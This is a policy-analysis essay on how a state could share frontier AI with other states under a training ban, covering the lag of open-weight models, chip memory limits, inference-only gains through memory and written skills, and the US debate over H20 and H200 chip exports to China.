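Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), nobody outside those companies can download any of them. For Belmark to run one on its own chips, Arland's government would have to get a company to hand over the model, its most valuable asset, with no guarantee of getting every copy back. Similarly, AISI says that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor their use, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

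The company could instead run the model itself and let Belmark send it requests. Arland would then keep far more control, because it could limit Belmark's token budgets or offer a version with tighter safeguards. Anthropic already does something like this with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it sells only to organisations it has checked. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Belmark, however, would depend on the company to keep the model available. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until November 2027, and a ministry that had built its software around the model might then have to start again.

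Open-weight models don't have this problem, because no provider can change or withdraw a copy that Belmark has already downloaded. But a few companies supply most of the best ones, and several of the most important are Chinese: Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Chinese companies would therefore largely determine how far behind an American sponsor's recipients were. The supply of new open-weight models could also end. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

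Recipients are unlikely to shorten the lag by training their own models while good open-weight models exist. Training a model of some kind isn't especially expensive. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices, could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month at 40% of their peak speed. But Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took nearly ten times that much compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* guesses that the closest developers outside the United States and China are a couple of years behind. A state might still want its own model for its language or its independence.

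### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI has twice measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson repeated the measurement for Epoch AI, using the first five months of that year, and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

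For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the lag for the day. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The four-month figure is the average lag over the whole period.

The words "not significantly better" make a large difference to the result. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. On their central scores,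 K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release.

Six months also fits the eight-point gap better. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

To measure the lag in hacking ability, AISI compared the release dates of models that did about equally well. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with 100 million tokens per run. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Opus 4.5, was five months behind. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

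DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network attack than this range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives less weight to such results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. AISI warns that matching the closed models of February 2026 doesn't mean open-weight developers will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps it has seen.

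In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. The index differs from AISI's tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag had grown.

### Do benchmarks understate the lag?

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons to think their figure is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores that everyone can see. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models, so a comparison of released models leaves those out. The second reason matters a lot when the sponsor is a state, since its government may get to use a model months before the public does.

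The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags than Epoch AI's average. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking specifically, CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6.

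In CAISI's software tests, the gap between models depended heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, the scores were 42% and 78%. The tasks may explain part of the wider gap, because PortBench involves rewriting a whole program in another programming language, while SWE-bench involves fixing existing code. But GLM-5.2 also scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although GLM-5.2's developer had placed it between two later versions of Opus on coding. Public mathematics tests barely separated the models, since every model CAISI compared scored 95% or more.

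Kimi K3 shows that a model's first results can be a poor guide to its wider abilities. When Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of an American lead of six to twelve months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the gap had shrunk to a few weeks. The British and American institutes then tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

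In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He also notes that all its benchmark scores came from the maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. Some of K3's apparent catching up therefore came from test-time scaling, which a recipient with plenty of chips could also use.

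About six months seems a better estimate of the lag behind the frontier than four, and the lag could be longer on long, unfamiliar work. It doesn't seem to be disappearing. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Enough memory to hold the model

A recipient may be free to download a model but unable to run it. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, they take up 2,800 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits they take up half as much, but the coarser rounding can make a model worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on H200, B200 and B300 chips after checking that the rounding did no significant harm.

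Even in a mixture-of-experts model, the chips have to hold all the weights, because each token may need different ones. The smallest number of chips that can hold one copy is the size of the model divided by the memory of each chip.

| Chip and its memory | One trillion weights at 8 bits | Kimi K3 at 8 bits | Kimi K3 at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card, 24 GB | 42 | 117 | 59 |
| H100, 80 GB | 13 | 35 | 18 |
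| H200, 141 GB | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| B300, 288 GB | 4 | 10 | 5 |

Real systems need more memory than this, because the chips must also store the text of every conversation in progress. Kimi K3 can take in up to a million tokens at once. A recipient can keep part of the model in slower memory, but generating each token then takes much longer, which rules out the very long runs that make an older model competitive.

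Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed limiting the bandwidth between machines to block training, but the size of the model also complicates this. A server with eight B300s holds 2,304 GB, so Kimi K3 at 8 bits needs two servers, which must exchange data for every token. If the model represents a token with 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, two servers processing 1,000 tokens a second would exchange about 16 MB/s. A cap could still fit between this and the 1 GB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training, but training would use about 60 times as much bandwidth as inference instead of 100,000 times.

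Chips with little memory would limit recipients to smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Supplying such chips might therefore increase recipients' lag from about six months to about a year, at least on benchmarks, where small models tend to do best.

### Four ways to supply weights

Suppose that at the signing, Arland's best model can do tasks that take a person up to 40 hours, and that this limit doubles every six months as long as Arland keeps training. (Mozilla fits a doubling time of 5.5 months to METR's data on closed models.) Arland can do 10,000 ten-hour tasks a day and Belmark can do 1,000. Neither adds chips. Each side's daily output triples every year if it gets new weights, and grows 25% a year if only its serving software improves.

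In the fourth case below, everyone stops large training runs, so Belmark's weights stay six months older than Arland's. Under the example's assumptions, the length of the tasks each side can do doubles over two years because of scaffolds and longer inference runs.

| Case | Hardest task after two years: Arland / Belmark | Peak gap, at signing and after two years | Volume gap, at signing and after two years |
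|---|---|---|---|
| Arland gives Belmark its newest weights at signing and none later | 640 / 40 hours | 0, then 600 hours | 9,000, then 88,000 tasks a day |
| Arland sends each new model twelve months late | 640 / 160 hours | 30, then 480 hours | 9,000, then 81,000 |
| Belmark runs open-weight models that trail by six months | 640 / 320 hours | 20, then 320 hours | 9,000, then 81,000 |
| Nobody trains large models | 80 / 40 hours | 20, then 40 hours | 9,000, then 14,000 |

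With frozen weights, Belmark starts level with Arland and then falls behind without limit, but for the first year it is better off than if Arland sent every model twelve months late. With that fixed delay, the hardest task Arland's models can do stays four times as long as the hardest Belmark's can do, though the difference in hours keeps growing. Open-weight models work like a shorter delay that Arland doesn't control.

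Extra inference can compensate for frozen weights for a while. AISI got a sixfold longer time horizon by using twenty times as many tokens. If the same held for Belmark's work, its old model could match Arland's ordinary results for about fifteen months, while doing a twentieth as many tasks. But Arland can also raise its own token budget.

Belmark is unlikely to keep the frozen weights that long if it can download others. After six months open-weight models would be as good, and soon afterwards better. A sponsor can therefore impose a lag of a year or more only if the agreement forbids recipients to use newer open-weight models, the chips can't hold them, or developers stop publishing them. The lag could even vanish if Mozilla's figures are right, since they show the task length of open-weight models doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in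 about eleven months, but the record is too short to make that forecast reliable.

### If nobody can train

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement comes close to the fourth case. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller runs without either. People could keep using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, too little for Kimi K3 even with 4-bit weights, so anyone using H100s would need a monitored facility to run the largest open-weight models.

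The draft suggests attracting hesitant states by offering them access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This resembles inference-only sharing, except that the sponsors also accept the training ban. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and it openly gives up the American lead in AI.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about ten times as much compute and GPT-5 perhaps 66 times, though Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. But if training efficiency triples each year, as the draft assumes from past trends, a permitted run would produce a model as good as V4 Pro after about two years and one as good as GPT-5 after about four.

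The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms. The concern is sudden jumps as well as the steady trend, since the transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute when it appeared. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help uncover secret work. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

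With bigger runs and better training methods ruled out, inference and scaffolds become the main ways left to make AI more capable. Both sides can give their models more time and more attempts, improve their verifiers and add chips. It is hard to judge how much of this the research limits would allow. The draft lists innovations that make much better use of inference among the major risks to the agreement. A powerful general-purpose scaffold might therefore be banned, but software that fits a model to hospital records presumably would not be. Limits on scaffolds would also be harder to enforce than limits on training methods. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, but many more programmers could improve a scaffold, and they wouldn't need a large cluster.

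A halt also stops the recipient's training deficit from growing. If training compute had been rising fivefold a year, six-month-old weights would have had about 2.2 times less of it than the newest ones. By Ord's exchange rate, Belmark could make that up with 2 to 5 times more inference per task, and would still need the same multiple ten years later. Arland's remaining advantages would be its extra chips and any extra gains its better model gets from long runs. If Arland shared its best existing weights, the peak gap would depend almost entirely on compute and software.

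According to the draft itself, inference scaling could undermine it. Its assessment is that it would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, states would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

### Weights without compute

Ord argues that test-time scaling makes weights somewhat less important and inference compute more important. If a model needs a hundred times more inference to do its best work, most of the cost is in running it. Someone who downloads the weights for free still has to pay that cost, so open-weight models become less useful to most people and less worrying to those who fear the spread of capabilities.

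An inference-only grant removes this obstacle. Belmark could already download Kimi K3 but lacked the chips to run it at maximum effort on thousands of problems. By supplying them, Arland makes every set of weights Belmark can get more valuable, including those from Arland's rivals. A sponsor that counts on withholding its own models would be giving away compute, which increasingly matters more than the weights it keeps.

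Arland can still limit the amount of compute, even if it can't control which weights Belmark runs. A limit preserves the volume gap well but the peak gap poorly, because a few hard tasks may not take much compute in total. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Any grant large enough to be useful to a ministry could spare $1,000 of compute.

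## Can gains from inference accumulate without training?

Because Belmark's model has frozen weights, using a hundred times the usual compute on a hard problem on Monday does not make it better at a similar problem on Tuesday. Arland can train its next model on answers that took this much compute, so that the new model gives equally good answers with the usual amount. How far Belmark falls behind depends on how well this training works and how much Belmark can store outside the weights.

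### Turning inference into a better model

Arland's method is known as iterated distillation and amplification. The developer first amplifies a model by giving it extra inference so that it does better work than usual, then distils the better results into a new model that doesn't need the extra inference. The developer repeats the cycle with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Google DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher, starting from completely random play. A single network both suggested moves and estimated who would win. By Ord's account, each cycle had three steps:

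1. Two copies of the current network played 25,000 games against each other. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, so both sides played much better than the network could alone.
2. Training brought the network's first guess closer to the move the search had chosen, and its forecast closer to the actual result of the game.
3. The improved network guided the search in the next batch of games.

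DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* explains that each improved network made the search stronger, which gave the next training cycle better moves to learn from. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had passed the AlphaGo version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 cycles.

Its final Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Even so, training had taken the network alone from random moves to professional play. In an earlier Forethought essay, Ord explains that the network plateaued because it could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose.

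A compliant recipient is like someone who is given one of these networks but may not change it. The recipient can run the search for as long as it pays for the calls, but it may not train the network on the moves the search finds.

Suppose a hundredfold increase in inference improves a language model, and distillation keeps the whole improvement. After one cycle, Arland's new model does with the ordinary amount of inference what Belmark's old one does with 100 times as much. After a second equally good cycle, Belmark would need 10,000 times the ordinary amount to keep up, and after a third, a million times. Its model would probably plateau long before that.

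Arland's costs are very different. If it makes a million training examples, each at 100 times the price of an ordinary task, it spends as much as it would on 100 million ordinary tasks. After training, it saves 99 times the ordinary price on each task that would otherwise have needed the long run. At 10,000 such tasks a day, it recovers the inference cost in a little over 100 days, though it also has to pay for the training.

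### How far language models have followed

In practice, distillation loses some of the improvement, as the gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings shows. It is also unclear how many cycles a language model could go through. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would be one cycle. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is similar, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. But Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company use the full method successfully on language models, and that this "should give pause regarding its usefulness".

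He lists several ways it could fail. The gains might level off quickly, each cycle might need a larger model or take too long, or the engineering might take years. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. In Go, the rules determine who won, so training never rewards a loss that looks like a win. But a developer that distils unchecked legal advice would train the mistakes into the next model along with the good answers.

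A simpler way for a sponsor to benefit from inference is to use it to make pre-training data. A reasoning model can write many proofs and programs, test them, and add the best to the next base model's training text. Ord estimates that the web holds about 30 times as much text as GPT-4's pre-training used, but he thinks a shortage of good text holds developers back. Better synthetic text would let them resume scaling up pre-training, even if the AlphaGo Zero cycle never worked for language models.

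### What a recipient can keep

Belmark keeps some of its gains when a task ends. It only has to find a proof once. If its model writes and tests a program for checking pension claims, the program can run for years without the model. Scientific findings last too, though Arland also has them once Belmark publishes them.

Belmark can also store know-how. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a typical system. Before a task, the agent searches a library for a relevant "skill", which is a written procedure that may come with scripts and examples. It follows the procedure, then revises the library based on how the task went. The weights never change, so a recipient could do all this under the ban.

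Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared this kind of learning with training. They gave a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of office apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model attempted the tasks in each setting one after another. They scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. "Memory" meant putting records of past attempts into the model's context, the text it reads before answering.

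| Average success rate | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated by reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |

Memory alone added about 21 points and training alone about 8. For a model that already had the best form of memory, training added only about 2 points. If larger models behave the same way, a ministry loses little by being unable to fine-tune a model on its own records. But the training in this experiment used light updates from a few dozen tasks, so the result doesn't show that memory can replace a new base model.

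The agent with memory worked faster because it already had information about its environment. In the office apps, it almost stopped looking up documentation. It also began to skip checks that it still needed. In all 16 attempts at the last database task in one sequence, it submitted its answer without running a query. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. A recipient limited to inference would have to restore it with instructions or a scaffold that requires the checks.

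Memory can help even more on tasks that recur. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested frozen models on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with four tries at each task. After every try, the agent wrote a short rule for next time. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. Part of the second gain came from remembering the answer to the same task. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

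The most useful of these results for a recipient is that memory can move between models. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, gained 22 percentage points from rules that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, while Sonnet gained about 7 from Mistral's. Belmark could therefore keep its library when it changes models, and it could benefit from a library built with a stronger model that it isn't allowed to have.

### Where memory stops helping

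Records of past work eventually fill the model's context, and rereading them uses compute on every task. The model can condense them into general lessons, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that doing this repeatedly damages the memory. In its experiment, agents managed their own notes over 400 steps of a stream of grid puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
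|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The weaker models had larger peak gains, partly because they had more room to improve. But DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 50 points both without memory and at the end.

In another test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 puzzles that it could solve every time without notes. It then updated its notes after each puzzle, and was given the correct solutions to work from. By the tenth round, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated rewriting, which drops details, merges lessons from different kinds of puzzle and turns narrow rules into general ones. Keeping the original records generally worked about as well as the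 condensed lessons or better, but the records can't grow forever.

Frontier models also struggle to learn from experience in more realistic work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) contains six long tasks, each with a hidden pattern that an agent could discover. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, closed about 25% of the gap between its score without experience and the maximum. Elaborate memory systems did no better. With GPT-5.4, one of them closed 9% of the gap at about $63 a run, while simply keeping the history in context closed 20% at $18.

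Some of the failures would matter to a ministry. When the layout of a database changed halfway through, agents often held on to what they had learned about the old layout. On a task comparing medical studies, even the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that there was something to learn. Most sequences had at most a few dozen problems, so it is hard to say how an agent would perform after years of work in one office.

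### Writing better instructions

Skills written by people avoid much of this trouble. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, from analysing scientific data to office work. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the same scaffold, the gap between GPT-5.5 and two open-weight models narrowed even though all three had the skills.

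| Model | Without skills | With human-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% |

GLM-5.1 with skills beat GPT-5.5 without them, and GPT-5.5's lead fell from about 19 points to 9 when both models had them. A recipient with good engineers and civil servants could therefore make up for part of a model's weakness by writing down how to do the work. A very weak model may benefit less. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which started with the lowest score, gained only 4 points.

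The exact figures need some caution. Zhang and Long (2026) audited the benchmark's code and public runs in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and found three tasks with flawed grading or unclear definitions, where skills appeared to add 75 points on average, and four tasks whose skill folders held only placeholders. The three flawed tasks would account for less than 3 points of the average gain across all 87 tasks, so the main result probably stands.

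When Li and colleagues asked agents to write their own skills before starting a task, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence.

Testing the skills seems to solve much of this problem. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies its failed attempts, proposes changes to a skill and runs the task again to see whether they helped. A separate reviewer rejects changes that do nothing useful. This raised GPT-6 Luna's success rate on 83 SkillsBench tasks from 45.5% to 60.7% without further training, above the 56.4% it reached with human-written skills. Improving one skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, fewer than AISI's smaller budget for a single attempt at its network attack. The skill can then be reused for every later task of the same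 kind.

Storing a model's results as written skills is the closest a recipient comes to distillation. Belmark runs the inference once and needs less compute each time it reuses the result. But the method needs a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, which many ministries lack. Tao and colleagues point out that the model stays fixed, so the gains are limited to what can be written down as skills.

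A sponsor can also write skills, and it can train models to use them better. *From Player to Master* (2026) describes a separate model trained to manage another model's memory across a series of games. This manager helped a frozen player with 14 billion weights, and then a much larger player it had never been paired with. Belmark could use such a manager if somebody supplied one, but training its own would break the ban.

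### AI research on inference alone

Belmark could also use its chips for AI research and apply some findings immediately, such as a better scaffold or faster serving software. In a second experiment by Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna wrote code for three small neural networks. When it used the skill it had developed, its code ran 1.62 times as fast as the standard version on average, compared with 1.02 times without the skill. Belmark should expect smaller speedups in commercial serving software, which already has far better code than these standard versions.

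Some recursive improvement is possible even without training. Tao and colleagues' agent also improved its own instructions for improving skills, and this step accounts for the rise from 55.9% to the final 60.7%. Arland's version of the loop can go further because a better model can help train an even better one, while Belmark can change only the software and text around the same weights.

It isn't clear how much research today's models can do without people. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic reported the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but this figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's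 own models.

An outside test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished conference research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This suggests that running experiments is easier for agents than deciding which experiments matter and what they show, though two cases are limited evidence and newer models may do better.

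Even an excellent automated researcher would need compute for those experiments. Someone who thinks of a better training method has to train models with and without it, usually at several sizes, to find out whether it works. Under a strict ban, Belmark couldn't train even the smallest of these models. It could publish the idea and hope that someone else tried it, but then others, including Arland, could use it.

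Developers' accounts give a rough idea of how much compute research and development takes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. The ratio was higher at two Chinese developers. MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on compute for research and development as on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 20 times as much in the first half.

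Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections. The figures also don't separate experiments from final training runs, or show how much inference researchers used. Still, a developer limited to inference could not have done most of what Anthropic did with the larger sum.

Belmark's answers, proofs and records of successful attempts could also be used to train a model elsewhere, which would weaken the arrangement even if nobody trained on the shared chips.

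## What do exports of inference-capable chips show?

American sales of AI chips to China are the closest real example of one state supplying another with inference compute. In 2025 and 2026, officials and researchers argued over whether a chip that runs models well but trains them slowly would threaten the American lead. The example is imperfect because the Chinese buyers never agreed to stop training. The chips can also train models, and Chinese companies had other chips to train on.

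### Fast memory, slow arithmetic

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly by limiting how fast a chip can do arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within those limits. The H20 does arithmetic about 85% slower than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China at the time, but its memory is larger and faster. The first three rows of the table come from *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* and a later comparison, both by Tom's Hardware. The other rows are calculated from those three for a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each.

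| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (data read per second) | 4.0 TB | 3.35 TB |
| Operations per second at 8 bits | 296 trillion | 1,980 trillion |
| Time to read all the weights once | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Time to do the arithmetic for one token | 0.5 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Top speed in a single conversation | 57 tokens per second | 48 tokens per second |

To write one token, the chip must read all 70 GB of weights from memory but does only about two operations with each weight. The H20 and H100 both spend nearly all their time waiting for memory, so the H20's faster memory makes it about 19% faster despite its slow arithmetic. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, similarly claims that the H20 is over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference.

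The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the model's weights once and use them to write the next token in every open conversation. In the time this reading takes, the H20 can do the arithmetic for about 37 conversations and the H100 for about 296. Beyond 37, the H20 starts to slow down, and with enough conversations the H100 can produce several times as many tokens.

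The H20 also has an advantage on long runs, because a chip has to store the earlier text of each conversation and read it back for every new token. With this model loaded, the H20 has 26 GB left for that text and the H100 has 10 GB. The H20 is therefore best suited to the long reasoning that helps an older model compete. It doesn't have the same advantage when reading a long document, because a chip can process many of the document's tokens at once and arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

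Pre-training also processes many tokens at once. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 9 days to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 H20s would take about 59 days. A buyer of H20s can still train a large model by waiting longer or buying more chips. The H20 is better suited to reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time generating attempts.

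### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. These features make the H20 good at inference, but the government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

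Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and later reported a charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Supporters of the sales argued that the H20 was too far behind Nvidia's best chips to matter. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called it a "deprecated chip" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, China's leading chip designer (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ranked the H20 "fourth best" among Nvidia's products and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Jensen Huang,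 then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that export controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their competition.

Opponents thought supporters were judging the H20 by the wrong measure. Former officials and other national security professionals called it "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in a letter to Lutnick published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) quotes their argument that Nvidia had optimised the chip for inference, the process behind the recent gains of reasoning models.

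*The H20 Problem*, published in April 2025 by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the fullest version of this case. It argues that inference used to matter little for developing frontier models but now contributes in three ways: developers use it to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, and finished models use it to reason for longer.

The report also objected to the number of chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock. Together, those chips could do as much arithmetic as about 194,000 H100s, but they had the memory bandwidth of about 1.55 million. The order would therefore have added a lot of capacity for pre-training and much more for generating text.

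Lutnick's ranking compares single chips, so it doesn't account for how many the buyer orders. The ranking also depends on the task, since the H20 can outperform the then-banned H100 at generating long answers. The opponents had the better argument on both points.

But much of their case would not apply to a recipient that obeyed a training ban, because reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data both change a model's weights. Belmark could use H20s only to let models reason longer and to serve more users, so the chips would help it narrow Arland's lead less than they would help a Chinese developer.

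The Institute for Progress also suspected that the buyers were using H20s for ordinary training. Tencent's reports suggested that it might have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them. The think tank calculated that this would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to be legal, and concluded that Tencent had probably built an illegal one. The calculation alone is weak evidence of an illegal cluster, because a company could wait four months. But it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell from a chip's design how its owner uses it.

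In an August 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, suggested selling China only chips slightly better than those it could make in large numbers. He also suggested holding China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Like any limit on quantity, this cap would preserve the volume gap better than the peak gap.

### A better chip that Beijing turned away

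In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at over six times that of the H20. According to a later analysis by the Institute for Progress, the H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and newer memory. After this decision, the policy no longer resembled an inference-only one, because the H200 is good at both training and inference.

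*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) set the terms in January 2026. The bureau, which controls exports for the Commerce Department, would consider applications case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples before export, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The rule mentions training and inference together and does not restrict the chips to either use.

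It also requires exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. The Institute for Progress had made the same objection to H20 exports, since Nvidia could already sell every chip it made. The same problem applies to a sponsor that gives chips away. While chips are scarce, each one it sends to Belmark is one fewer for Arland's companies, so Belmark's gain and Arland's loss both narrow the volume gap.

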